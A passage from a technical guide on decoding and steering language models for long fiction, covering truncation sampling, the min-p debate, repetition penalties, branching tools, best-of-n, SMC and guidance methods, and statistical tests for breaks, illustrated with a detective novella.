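| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% | |
| Full distribution | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% | 0.08 |
| Top-k 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% | 0.94 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.97 |

Sampling from the full distribution produced text that was far too surprising. In one example, the model's continuation of a news story about stranded whales included a nonexistent animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed an "unreliable tail" of tokens whose combined probability is too high. Greedy decoding made text too predictable. They suspect that real prose seldom consists of the most likely words because people avoid stating the obvious.

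Their results are good evidence for removing some of the tail but weaker evidence for top-p in particular, because top-k did almost as well once $k$ was 640 instead of 40. The researchers also had to mix 10% of the full distribution back in to compute the HUSE scores. Without this, a truncated distribution gives zero probability to any human passage that contains an excluded word, which brings the score close to zero.

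Truncation can also exclude words a novelist needs. If the right word for a harbour tax is outside the allowed set, the model can never write it, however many times she samples. Cao and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that truncation improves quality but reduces diversity.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p spread first among hobbyists who ran open models at home. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) then claimed that it gives better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. In one example, a sentence about rainbows and the dispersion of "light", the probability of "light" falls from 98% at temperature 1 to 34% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p raises it only to 38%, while min-p raises it to 81% and leaves "sunlight" as the only alternative.

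The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) later re-examined its data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed with nearly all of its conclusions.

Much of the argument is about a study in which 54 people rated stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The original paper compared min-p with top-p but left out the scores for plain sampling, which were a third of the total. It also pooled all the settings into one statistical test, including top-p at 0.1, which excludes so many tokens that the three stories people read were nearly the same. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped that setting and ran 12 separate comparisons, of which five favoured min-p at the 5% significance level. After they corrected for the number of tests, only min-p's higher quality score than plain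 sampling at a temperature of 3 was still significant.

In reply, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a second study with complete stories and more usual settings. Three of the settings had these average quality ratings:

| Temperature | Full distribution | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |

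Both sides take this study as support. Min-p clearly still works at temperatures that ruin the alternatives' output, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it clearly leads only at temperatures high enough to lower its own scores.

The ratings give little reason to use a temperature of 2 for the Pellow novella. With min-p at 0.1, the diversity rating was 6.97 at a temperature of 1 and 7.10 at 2, a difference well within the margin of error. With the looser setting of 0.05, quality fell from 7.33 at a temperature of 1 to 6.03 at 2. The paper reports that diversity rose from 6.63 to 7.80, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the second figure as 5.80 from the posted data, which would mean diversity fell.

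The critics also tested nine models on school mathematics, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures and with six values for each truncation rule. When each rule was tuned over the same number of settings, min-p did no better than the others. After a correction to the prompt format, min-p came out ahead on two of 12 models. A wrong token in a calculation does more harm than an odd word in a story, so the test is weak evidence about prose.

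Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, because their search had turned up many false matches. Min-p is widely available in software, but that doesn't show that it works better.

### Tests from 2026, and the order of operations

Three of the min-p authors later co-wrote a much larger comparison. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen et al., 2026) reports that most samplers perform about the same at a temperature of 1, which is close to what the critics had said.

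La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, found much the same with 13 instruction-tuned models on questions with one right answer. Without truncation, six of them lost 17 to 38 points on the harder test when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because their output broke down before they reached an answer. Truncation recovered nearly all the loss. In the models that had held up, no truncation rule improved much on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 points.

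Two of the models in that test came from the same Llama base but had different post-training. One lost 38 points and the other lost 19. Post-training therefore affects how well a model tolerates high temperatures, and a temperature that suits a chat model may not suit its base.

At high temperatures it matters a great deal whether the software applies temperature before or after truncation. Take the peaked distribution at a temperature of 1.5. If truncation comes first, top-p 0.9 keeps its five tokens, and the temperature only evens out their chances. If temperature comes first, the tail grows from 8% to 53% of the probability, and top-p then keeps 655 tokens. Min-p changes much less, because

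$$\left(\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}}\right)^{1/T} \ge m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \ge m^{T}$$

At a temperature of 2, min-p 0.1 keeps the same tokens as min-p 0.01 does at a temperature of 1. Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because temperature scales the logits and their standard deviation by the same factor. In stories and other long texts, Roush and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p 0.9, but only from 1 to 14 for min-p 0.1.

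The sources disagree about whether Hugging Face's library applies temperature before or after truncation. Roush and colleagues write that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first and that llama.cpp applies it last. Nguyen and colleagues had blamed the weak results of their first study on Hugging Face applying it last. A writer can check her software by setting the temperature to 3 and top-p to 0.9. If the text is readable, truncation almost certainly comes first.

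In the test closest to writing a novella, Roush and colleagues made ten instruction-tuned models write for 16,000 tokens by blocking the end-of-text token. Another language model rated passages of the fiction from 1 to 10. At a temperature of 1, scores under every truncation rule started at about 5 and fell to about 2.5 by the end. At a temperature of 2, top-p and top-k produced gibberish from the first paragraph, min-p scores started at 3.8, and top-nσ scores followed nearly the same curve as at a temperature of 1.

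None of the sampling rules stopped the decline at a temperature of 1, so choosing one over another doesn't seem to protect a long story. Part of the decline probably comes from forcing models to continue after they would have stopped. When the models could end their own texts, at least 90% of the texts stayed coherent and free of loops under every rule at that temperature.

These results may not carry over to base models. At a temperature of 1, most of the rules typically kept only one or two tokens because the tuned models gave those tokens nearly all the probability, leaving little to remove. A base model usually spreads probability over more tokens. In the 2019 results for GPT-2, the full distribution and top-p 0.95 differed widely at the same temperature. A comparison of these rules on a current base model over thousands of tokens of fiction is hard to find, so the writer has to test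 her own model.

### Penalties for repetition

Truncation acts on how likely a token is, whereas a repetition penalty acts on whether it has already appeared. The oldest common version, which Keskar and colleagues introduced with CTRL, divides the logit of every token already in the text by a number $\alpha$ greater than 1. (Most software multiplies negative logits instead, so that the penalty always makes the token less likely.) Frequency and presence penalties subtract from the logit:

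$$\ell_i' = \ell_i - f\,n_i - g\,[n_i > 0]$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times token $i$ has appeared, $f$ is the frequency penalty, and $g$ is the presence penalty, which applies once no matter how often the token has appeared.

Dividing logits by $\alpha$ lowers large ones more than small ones. With $\alpha$ at 1.2, a token with a logit of 5 loses 0.8 nats, and one with a logit of 20 loses 3.3. The most probable words, which often include names, may therefore lose the most.

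The frequency penalty does more harm as the text gets longer, because it grows each time a word is repeated. Suppose a character's name, "Pellow", has appeared 60 times in the text that the software counts, and the model gives it a 90% chance of coming next. A frequency penalty of 0.1 subtracts 6 nats. If the alternatives are all words that haven't appeared yet, the name's chance falls to about 2%, and the sentence is likely to be about somebody new. The word "the" might have appeared 300 times and would lose 30 nats, so the grammar would break down as well.

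A presence penalty of 0.5 would reduce her chance only from 90% to 85%. After several thousand tokens, nearly every common word has appeared, so the penalty lowers them all equally. It still favours words that are new to the story, such as the name of an extra suspect or a piece of furniture.

Zhu and colleagues noticed two of these problems in GPT-2 XL. Penalizing every token since the start can push the text off its subject, so they counted only the last 100 tokens. A strong penalty also tends to end the text early, because the end-of-text token has never appeared and becomes more likely when other tokens are penalized. They corrected for this, and the two changes together raised the MAUVE score from 0.81 to 0.95. Their method always chose the most likely token after the penalties, and their texts were under 100 tokens long, so the results don't show how a penalty affects a chapter.

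DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalizes sequences instead of single words. If the last $n$ tokens match an earlier passage, the software lowers the logit of the token that followed that passage by

$$\text{penalty} = a\,b^{\,n-n_0}\quad \text{for } n \ge n_0$$

Typical values are 0.8 for $a$, 1.75 for $b$ and 2 for the allowed length $n_0$. With these settings, the penalty is 0.8 nats for a two-token match and 23 nats for an eight-token match, which makes an exact loop almost impossible to continue. Ordinary words are not penalized just for being common.

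The penalty still affects names and quotations. Suppose the model's tokens for "Detective Sergeant Ruth Pellow" are the first three words, "P" and "ellow". When the name is repeated, the four tokens before "ellow" match the earlier mention, so "ellow" receives a penalty of 2.45 nats. If its probability was 99.9% before the penalty, it falls to 98.9%, and about once in 90 full mentions the model writes a different surname, such as Parker or Penrose. Users can list tokens that restart the matching, such as line breaks and quotation marks, but that doesn't help in the middle of a name.

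DRY interferes more with deliberate repetition. In chapter nine, Pellow reads the clerk's words back to him: "The drawer had a lock, and I had no key." By the second half of the sentence, DRY makes the correct words nearly impossible, so Pellow misquotes him. In a detective story, readers may take the change for a clue. The writer should type the quotation herself, because the penalty affects only text that the software samples.

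### An order for tuning

Software defaults are often meant for chat. La Rosa gives 0.8 as the default temperature in llama.cpp, and some programs also turn on a penalty. The writer should begin by setting the temperature to 1 and switching off truncation and penalties to see what the model does by itself. She then generates 20 passages of 100 tokens from the middle of a scene and marks every loop and every word that makes no sense. She does the same from a page of dialogue and a page of description, because a setting that suits one may allow too much randomness in the other.

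Next she truncates the tail with one rule. Min-p at 0.02 is a gentle start. It keeps a token with a chance of one in 5,000, like the "cache" that turned a chapter into computer instructions, only when the most likely token has a chance of 1% or less. If nonsense words still appear, she can raise it to 0.05 and then 0.1, the range Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Top-p between 0.98 and 0.9 is a reasonable alternative. Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining truncation rules, since the usual values are meant for a rule used alone.

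She changes the temperature only after that, in steps of about 0.05. If the words are fine but scenes wander, she lowers it a little. If ten continuations all take the obvious course, she raises it or loosens the truncation. Changing the temperature first tends to lose more range. In the peaked example, a temperature of 0.8 leaves some of the tail in place and cuts the probability of the fifth good word from 4% to 2.7%.

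Penalties are the last setting to try, and only if she has seen a loop. She can first cut the loop out of the text and sample again, perhaps at a slightly higher temperature. If the loop returns, she can turn on DRY with the allowed length raised to about 6, so that it doesn't penalize a repeated five-token name, and turn it off again a few passages later.

She should repeat the first test every few chapters. Entropy may rise or fall as the text grows, so the settings that suited chapter one may be too loose or too tight by chapter eight.

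### Breaks that sampling can't prevent

Truncation prevents breaks that start with a very unlikely token. It can also protect a fact that the text already strongly supports. If the model gives "low" a 95% chance after "the pilot had drowned at" and "high" a 4% chance, min-p 0.05 removes "high", and the model always chooses "low". If the chances are 50% and 45% because the relevant chapter is no longer in the context window, no sensible setting will reliably prevent the error.

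Most of the other breaks, such as Pellow losing her temper, consist of likely words, so truncation leaves them alone.

Cautious settings can make a break more likely. Suppose a scene has ended neatly, and the model gives a 60% chance to the token that begins an author's note and 2% to each of 20 tokens that continue the story. A temperature of 0.8 raises the chance of the note to 78%. Min-p 0.05 removes every token below 3%, which includes all 20 continuations, so the note becomes certain. Tightening the settings further changes nothing, so the writer has to change the end of the scene.

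## Selecting and steering continuations

Two continuations sampled from the same point with the same settings can take a story in opposite directions. A writer can sample several and keep the one that suits her book, which is often her main means of controlling a base model.

### A tree of continuations

Most writing software shows a single version of the text. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, a page on gwern's website, notes that an AI Dungeon player could erase an output and rewind, but never saw the alternatives. Showing them would have required generating many more samples, most of which nobody would read.

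Loom is a writing tool that stores alternative continuations of a text in a tree. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes an early version that used GPT-3. Each node is a passage, and its branches are the passages that might follow it. The writer picks a node and asks for, say, eight continuations. She reads them, moves to the one she likes, edits it if necessary, and asks for eight more. If the story goes wrong, she returns to an earlier node and takes another branch. The model receives only the path from the first node to the current one, so a rejected branch stays available to the writer without influencing what the model writes next.

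One view shows the tree and another shows the current path as ordinary prose. Users can search the tree, bookmark nodes and group branches into chapters. The developers also added a place for notes outside the tree because people had been copying good passages into a separate file. A program can't easily combine a clerk's lie from one branch and a constable's joke from another in a single scene, so Reynolds and McDonell wanted editing to be as easy as generating. When generating was much easier, users tended to become passive and accept whatever the model offered.

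A story can leave open both what happens next and what is already true. Branching, or sampling several continuations from the same point, shows the writer both kinds of uncertainty. For example, if she samples eight continuations of "Pellow knew now that the man who had done it was", the names that appear show which characters the text has made look guilty so far. She can then delete all eight and carry on with chapter five.

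There is little evidence that choosing among branches produces good long fiction. Five people tested the tool over several months and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three reported a new sense of creative freedom. Reynolds and McDonell say that choosing branches made long-range coherence surprisingly easy to maintain, because the present scene often implies the important past events. That seems plausible for a character's grief or a war in the background, but much less so for a detail like the state of the tide on the night a character drowned. Reynolds and McDonell had no comparison group and didn't count how many samples people rejected. Measurements of how much human selection improves a long text are still hard to find.

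### How much a choice can do

*good ai samples*, another page on gwern's website, measures a choice among a model's outputs by how many bits of information the chooser supplies. Picking one of $n$ branches supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so picking one of eight supplies at most 3. The choice supplies less if two branches are nearly the same or if the pick is easy to predict.

That is a small part of what determines a passage. If a base model has an average entropy of 2.3 nats per token, 100 tokens contain about 332 bits, and the writer's choice accounts for about 1% of them. This may be enough when the choice determines whether the clerk lies. But the other 99% comes from the model, including details she never thought about and may have to accept.

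However, the information from successive choices adds up. Three successive choices, each among eight passages, supply up to 9 bits in total, as much as picking one of 512 finished drafts, but require reading only 24 passages.

When a writer wants something unlikely, typing it takes less work than sampling until it appears. An event that occurs in one continuation out of 1,000 takes about 1,000 samples to find. A ten-token phrase that averages 3 nats per token carries about 43 bits, and each choice among eight continuations supplies at most 3 bits, so 14 choices are not enough to specify it. A writer who wants a second body in the harbour can type the first half of the sentence in which someone finds it, then choose among the model's versions of the rest.

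Selection works very well against breaks. If 20% of independent samples contain a break, all four samples in a batch will contain one only $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, of the time. Over the novella's 200 passages, the chance of at least one such batch is about 27%, and she can sample again if it happens.

The samples all share one context, though, and sometimes the context causes the break. Suppose that at 5% of positions something in the text makes 90% of samples break, while elsewhere 16% do. The average is still about 20%, but all four samples now break together 3.3% of the time, about 20 times as often as before. When all four break, the odds are about 53 to 1 that she is at one of the bad positions, so she should change the text before sampling again.

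She can also choose in a less demanding way, by keeping the first acceptable sample. With a 20% break rate, this takes 1.25 samples per passage on average. For the whole novella that means reading about 15,000 words, compared with 96,000 if she reads eight branches every time. It also preserves more of the model's range. The passages she keeps follow the model's own distribution with the unacceptable ones removed:

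$$p(y\mid x, \text{acceptable}) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,[y \text{ is acceptable}]}{p(\text{acceptable}\mid x)}$$

If a writer always picks her favourite of eight continuations, her book will contain only the kind of passage she likes at first sight. Choosing this way suits an important scene better than a minor one, such as a walk along the harbour.

### Passage length and where to branch

Sampling shorter passages gives a writer more control for the same amount of sampling. Suppose a 100-token passage consists of five stretches of 20 tokens, and each has an independent 50% chance of going the way she wants. All five go her way in one passage out of 32 on average, so a batch of eight passages has only a 22% chance of including one. If she instead samples eight versions of each stretch and picks a good one before moving on, she succeeds 98% of the time. Both methods use 800 sampled tokens.

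But 20 tokens is about a dozen words, often too few to tell whether a sentence that looks fine leads anywhere. Choosing the most striking phrase every dozen words could also make the prose overwrought, even if each choice is sensible. Passages of 100 tokens are a reasonable default, with shorter ones for an interrogation in which a single reply matters.

Reynolds and McDonell advise against branching at fixed intervals, because forcing an alternative produces nonsense where the model gives its top token more than 99% of the probability. Their adaptive method samples different tokens at a position until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a token at 99% will nearly always be the only branch, while three tokens at 30% each will usually give three branches.

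This finds the places where the wording is uncertain, which may not be the places that matter to the plot. The constable's surname could be any of a hundred, and the choice hardly matters. When Pellow asks the clerk if he has a key, the model may be choosing between only two tokens, "yes" and "no", but the rest of the book depends on the answer. The writer should therefore branch just before a reply, a discovery or an arrival, even if the model gives one continuation a fairly high probability.

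### Deleting a break before continuing

A break left in the text becomes evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, so a writer should remove it before sampling again. Even if the rest of the passage is good, the next sample may not repair a bad last line, because the model will be continuing from it. If Pellow screams at the end of an otherwise excellent page, the writer should cut the scream and sample from the last good sentence.

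*language ex machina* is an essay that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote from a single heading and the mark that begins a quotation. A curator selected the continuations in Loom and made occasional small edits. The curator writes in the introduction that text which made no sense would never be selected for continuation, because it "would adversely affect further generations". The curator was also aiming for a group of ideas that later appeared in separate essays. The essay keeps to one subject and one style, which shows what patient selection can achieve, but readers see only the selected path and can't tell how many branches it took.

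Deleting also works on drift, but the writer has to be stricter because none of Pellow's slightly chatty lines looks like a break on its own. She can compare each batch with a page from chapter one and pick the branch in which Pellow talks least.

### Best-of-n

A program can choose among continuations. In best-of-$n$ sampling, it generates $n$ continuations, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The score might come from a classifier trained to recognize one property, or from an instruction-tuned model that answers a question such as "Does Pellow raise her voice in this passage?"

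With $n$ at 8, 57% of the passages the program keeps are in the top tenth by score, since $1-0.9^8$ is 0.57, and 0.4% are in the lower half. This strongly favors high-scoring passages, including those scored highly by mistake. Suppose 2% of passages get a top score for a bad reason, such as a tidy moral at the end. A batch of eight contains at least one of these 15% of the time, but a batch of 64 does so 73% of the time, so past a certain point a larger batch can make the story worse.

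The model's own probability is a poor score for choosing between continuations. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) searched hard for the most probable continuation of "The Fed says" under LLaMA 7B, a base model. They got the single word "no", followed by the end of the text, with a probability of about one in 125,000. Each individual long continuation was even less probable, because the model divides its probability among a vast number of them.

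Filtering a base model's continuations with a scorer that predicts what readers like may make the model sound more like an assistant, because the scorer favours the same pleasant passages that post-training does. It seems safer to have the program discard clear failures, such as an author's note or a raised voice, and let the writer choose among the rest.

Story-writing systems used this approach early. Re3, from 2022, first had a language model turn a premise into a setting, a cast and an outline. For each part of the story, it assembled a new prompt from the plan and the recent text, then sampled several continuations. Scorers ranked these by how well they followed from the previous passage and fitted the outline. A final step looked for contradictions about the characters and edited them out. The stories were more than 2,000 words long, about a sixth of the length of the Pellow novella.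 A successor, DOC, used a more detailed outline and also adjusted the model's word choices to keep each passage on its part of the plan. More recent work, such as Zierstek and colleagues' book-writing model, has moved the planning into training.

### Sequential Monte Carlo steering

Best-of-$n$ scores a passage only once it is complete, so it wastes computation on drafts that went wrong in the first sentence. Checking every token doesn't solve this by itself. Lew and colleagues asked for continuations of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters, and blocked any token that would break the rule. The model still began words such as "mortg", which has exactly five letters and can't be completed without breaking the rule.

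Their alternative, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) steering, develops several drafts at once and moves effort from the weak ones to the promising ones. It aims to sample from this distribution:

$$P(s) \;\propto\; p(s)\prod_{t} G_t(s_{t-1}, s_t)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the model's own probability for a text $s$, and $G_t$ is a score for the step from one partial draft, $s_{t-1}$, to the next, $s_t$. For a strict rule, the score is 1 if the draft can still satisfy it and 0 if it can't. The software then repeats three operations:

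1. **Extend.** Continue each of $N$ drafts in $K$ different ways.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each draft's weight by the score for its latest step.
3. **Resample.** Keep $N$ of the $NK$ candidates, with heavier ones more likely to survive.

If the software blocks tokens that break the rule, it also has to multiply each draft's score by the share of the model's probability that was on allowed tokens. Suppose that share was 90% in one draft and only 2% after "mortg" in another. The scores are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.02, so the second draft will probably be dropped at the next resampling. Lew and colleagues describe this as a kind of hindsight. A writer can apply it by hand. If nineteen out of twenty continuations of a passage fail, the passage was probably a bad choice, however good it looked.

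The same framework can fill a gap between two fixed pieces of text. Suppose a scene has the clerk leaving the office and must end with "The drawer was empty." The program proposes several bridges and scores each by the probability the model assigns to the final sentence after it. If the probabilities are one in 100 for one bridge and one in 1,000 for each of two others, the first gets 83% of the weight. In the published version, the chance of proposing a bridge halves with every extra token, which suits a missing phrase. A writer who wanted a 100-token bridge would have to change that rule.

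Another use is to find text that is likely under several prompts at once. One prompt could contain the recent pages of the story, and another could contain the same pages plus a note about Pellow's character. A continuation then scores well only if it is likely under both.

Lew and colleagues report that their method uses about as much computation as beam search, the standard method for developing several drafts in parallel. Drafts often share their opening words, so the software stores the model's calculations for those words and reuses them. The method can reduce variety, because all the surviving drafts may descend from one early sentence after a few rounds. To limit this, the resampling step never keeps two copies of the same candidate. It always keeps the candidates with the highest weights and draws the others at random with corrected weights.

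The 2023 paper offers short demonstrations on LLaMA models but no measurements on stories. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) extends the approach to rules about both form and meaning, and *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) also builds on it, but neither is about long fiction. SMC steering can be only as good as its scores. A program can easily check a rule about word length at every step, but a rule like "The reader must not suspect the clerk" is much harder to check from half a sentence.

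### Steering with a classifier

The remaining methods change the probabilities before the software draws a token, so they need only one draft. FUDGE, a method from 2021, does this with a classifier that estimates from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have a property $a$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t}, a)\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;p(a\mid y_{\le t})$$

Suppose the word after "Pellow" has a 30% chance of being "said" and a 10% chance of being "shouted". The classifier gives the passage a 90% chance of staying calm after "said" and a 5% chance after "shouted". Multiplying the probabilities for each word gives 0.27 and 0.005, so the odds in favour of "said" rise from 3:1 to 54:1.

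The formula is exact if the classifier's probabilities are exact. Training the classifier requires many passages labeled calm or angry, cut off at different points so that it learns to judge unfinished text. The software then has to run the classifier on every candidate token, or at least on the few hundred most likely. The original tests covered rhyming couplets, topic control and the formality of translations, all in short texts. As a novella grew longer, the classifier would be judging Pellow's temper from text less and less like its training examples.

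### Classifier-free guidance

Sanchez and colleagues adapted another method, classifier-free guidance, from image generation to language models in 2023. It needs no classifier because the model itself supplies the comparison. The software exaggerates the effect of an instruction or note $c$, just as Fan and colleagues amplified their labels. Written with probabilities, the calculation is

$$\tilde p(y_t)\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t},c)\left[\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},c)}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\right]^{\gamma-1}$$

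With $\gamma$ at 1, this is ordinary sampling with the note in the context. Values above 1 give the note more influence. Suppose "quietly" has a probability of 4% with a note about Pellow's patience and 2% without it. Before rescaling, a $\gamma$ of 1.5 raises the 4% to 5.7%, and a $\gamma$ of 3 raises it to 16%. A word the note doesn't affect keeps its probability until rescaling.

Guidance can make rare tokens too likely. If the note raises an odd token's probability a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, a $\gamma$ of 3 would make that token much more likely than any other. The writer should therefore truncate the tail before applying guidance and keep $\gamma$ close to 1.

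In Fan and colleagues' 64-token texts, amplification clearly helped the model trained with labels but hardly changed the ordinary base model's scores. Guidance amplifies an existing effect, so a writer should first check that her note changes the continuations at all. Sanchez and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, but mostly on questions, code and translation.

Guidance might work well in a long story. While Pellow is in character, the pages already imply that she is patient, so adding the note barely changes the model's predictions and guidance has little effect. If she drifts, the gap between the predictions with and without the note should widen, and guidance would push harder. The formula implies this only if the model still responds to the note after several thousand tokens of drifting text, and nobody seems to have tested that.

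### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model while it runs. The simplest version starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "Pellow, patient as ever, turned to the witness and" and the same words with "furious" in place of "patient". For each pair, the software records the model's activations at the last token in one of its layers. The average difference is a vector, and during generation the software adds a multiple of it to the activations $h$:

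$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{patient}} - h_i^{\text{furious}}\right), \qquad h' = h + m\,v$$

A negative strength $m$ would make Pellow angrier. Bigelow and colleagues found that this kind of steering adds to the evidence from examples in the context. Steering takes up no room in the context window and adds no note that could leak into the prose.

It also requires access to the model's weights, and results vary a great deal. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) compared simple vector addition with a trained method that rotates and rescales parts of the model's weight matrices. Training used 800 pairs of template sentences containing "honest" or "dishonest", and the test was 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas. The score rewards answers that flip in the intended direction and penalizes flips in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions, such as arithmetic or a favourite colour.

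On Gemma 3 1B, the trained method scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a prompt written by another model, 4.5 for a plain prompt and zero for vector addition. The trained method also had large side effects, flipping 30% of the answers about honesty and 47% of the answers to the unrelated questions. If something similar happened in the novella, steering Pellow towards patience might also change what she remembers about the tide.

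Clark then tried the method on OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training:

| Stage | Instruct branch | Reasoning branch |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| After DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Final model | 0.3 | 6.4 |

The base model scored 0.0 on this measure, which Clark writes was "possibly due to lack of instruction-following". A base model may not treat a dilemma as a yes-or-no question. The score also can't fall below zero, so it would be 0.0 if steering did nothing or if it flipped as many answers the wrong way as the right way.

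Every OLMo score is also low. Clark reports that scores typically vary by 5 to 7 points between training runs, enough to account for nearly all the differences in the table, and that the default settings often fail on models with more than 4 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that base models resist steering in general. It provides almost no evidence about fiction, since nobody measured whether the base model's prose changed.

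Clark limits how far steering can shift each next-token distribution and derives a bound on the chance that steered and unsteered texts diverge. At an entropy of 2 nats, the limit lets steering move up to 43% of the probability at a single token. The bound exceeds 100% by the third token, so it provides no guarantee for a 100-token passage.

### Costs and evidence at length

| Method | Extra computation | Effect on variety | Longest relevant evidence |
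|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable sample | 25% more at a 20% break rate, plus reading | Removes only what the writer rejects | No measurements |
| Choice among 8 by hand | 8 times the sampling, plus reading | Narrows to the writer's taste | Long stories by five users, unmeasured |
| Best-of-8 with a scorer | 8 times the sampling, plus scoring | Narrows to the scorer's taste | About 2,000 words (Re3) |
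| SMC steering with $N$ drafts | At least $N$ times, less what drafts share | Drafts may share one ancestor | Short demonstrations |
| Classifier (FUDGE) | One classifier run per candidate token | Depends on the classifier | Couplets and other short texts |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2 runs of the model per token | Narrows as $\gamma$ rises | 64 tokens for the labels above |
| Activation steering | Very little per token; seconds to about an hour to prepare | Can change unrelated behaviour | Yes-or-no answers for the base model above |

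Methods that act on every token can have effects that compound over a long text. An adjustment that makes "quietly" slightly more likely applies 20,000 times over the novella, and each "quietly" makes the next one more likely still. A writer who uses guidance or activation steering should switch it on for a scene that needs it, such as the interrogation in which Pellow keeps losing her temper, and switch it off once a page or two of good text is enough to sustain the effect.

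## Measuring control over a long text

If a writer turns on guidance for an interrogation scene and Pellow stays calm, the writer can't tell whether the guidance helped, because Pellow might have stayed calm without it. To find out, the writer needs to compare many continuations generated with guidance to many generated without it.

### A test procedure

1. **State the property.** A stranger should be able to check it in a single passage. "Pellow stays in character" is too vague, but "Pellow doesn't shout, swear or threaten anyone" will do.
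2. **Fix the openings.** Collect about 40 pages from different scenes and save the exact text that the software sends to the model, including the title page and any notes.
3. **Generate.** From every opening, sample the same number of continuations under each setting, all to the same length, and edit none of them.
4. **Score by position.** Cut each continuation into 100-token passages, number them, and check each one without knowing which setting produced it.
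5. **Compare the settings opening by opening.**

Suppose she samples one continuation per opening, and 11 of the 40 break under setting A but only 3 under setting B. Two openings break under both settings, so they don't help her choose. Of the other ten that break, nine break only under A and one only under B. If the settings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. If she tried many settings before finding B, she should test it again on new openings, because the best of many results is partly luck.

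Short openings test only the first chapters. To test later ones, she can save the context at passages 50, 100 and 150 of her own draft and use those as openings too.

Each kind of failure needs its own measure:

| Failure | Measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Break | Position of the first passage that fails the yes-or-no check | Many early failures |
| Drift | A graded score for each passage, such as the average length of Pellow's replies | A steady slope in most stories |
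| Loop | Share of a passage's eight-token sequences that already occur in the story | A sudden rise |
| Loss of variety | Number of different events among 20 continuations of one opening | Fewer events under one setting, or later in the book |

She should plot the drift score for individual stories as well as the average, because a few bad breaks can also move the average. The measure of variety helps detect false success, since a setting can avoid every break by producing the same dull scene 20 times.

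### Break-free curves

A break-free curve shows the share of stories that have not yet broken at each length. Only the first break in a story counts, because everything after it comes from a damaged context. Some stories also end before the test does. The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses those stories for as long as they last:

$$S(k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

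Here $n_j$ is the number of unbroken stories still running at the start of stretch $j$, and $d_j$ is the number that break during it. With 50 invented stories and stretches of ten passages, the calculation might go like this:

| Passages | Still running | First breaks | End without a break | Share free of breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 45 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 21–30 | 36 | 9 | 3 | 60% |
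| 31–40 | 24 | 8 | | 40% |

Each early ending falls at the close of a stretch, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Counting the seven stories that ended early as successes would give 46% at passage 40, and counting them as failures would give 32%. The 40% estimate assumes that they would have continued much like the others. A writer who regards an early ending as a failure should record it as a break.

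The curve is easiest to read on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a constant break rate gives a straight line. In this example the line bends downward because the share of stories lost in each stretch rises from 10% to 33%. A line that flattens out suggests that only some openings are safe.

### How many passages to test

If the break rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no breaks in $n$ independent passages is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test:

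$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 passages are all clean, meaning they have no breaks, we can say with 95% confidence that the break rate is below about 1%. The novella has a 90% chance of having no breaks if the rate is 0.05%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 clean passages, or 600,000 tokens. If one break turns up, the test needs about 9,500 passages, and if two turn up, it needs about 12,600.

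Passages from one story aren't independent, because they share an opening and each becomes part of the context for the next. Survey statisticians handle a similar problem with an effective sample size. With $m$ passages per story and a correlation of $\rho$ between passages of the same story, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

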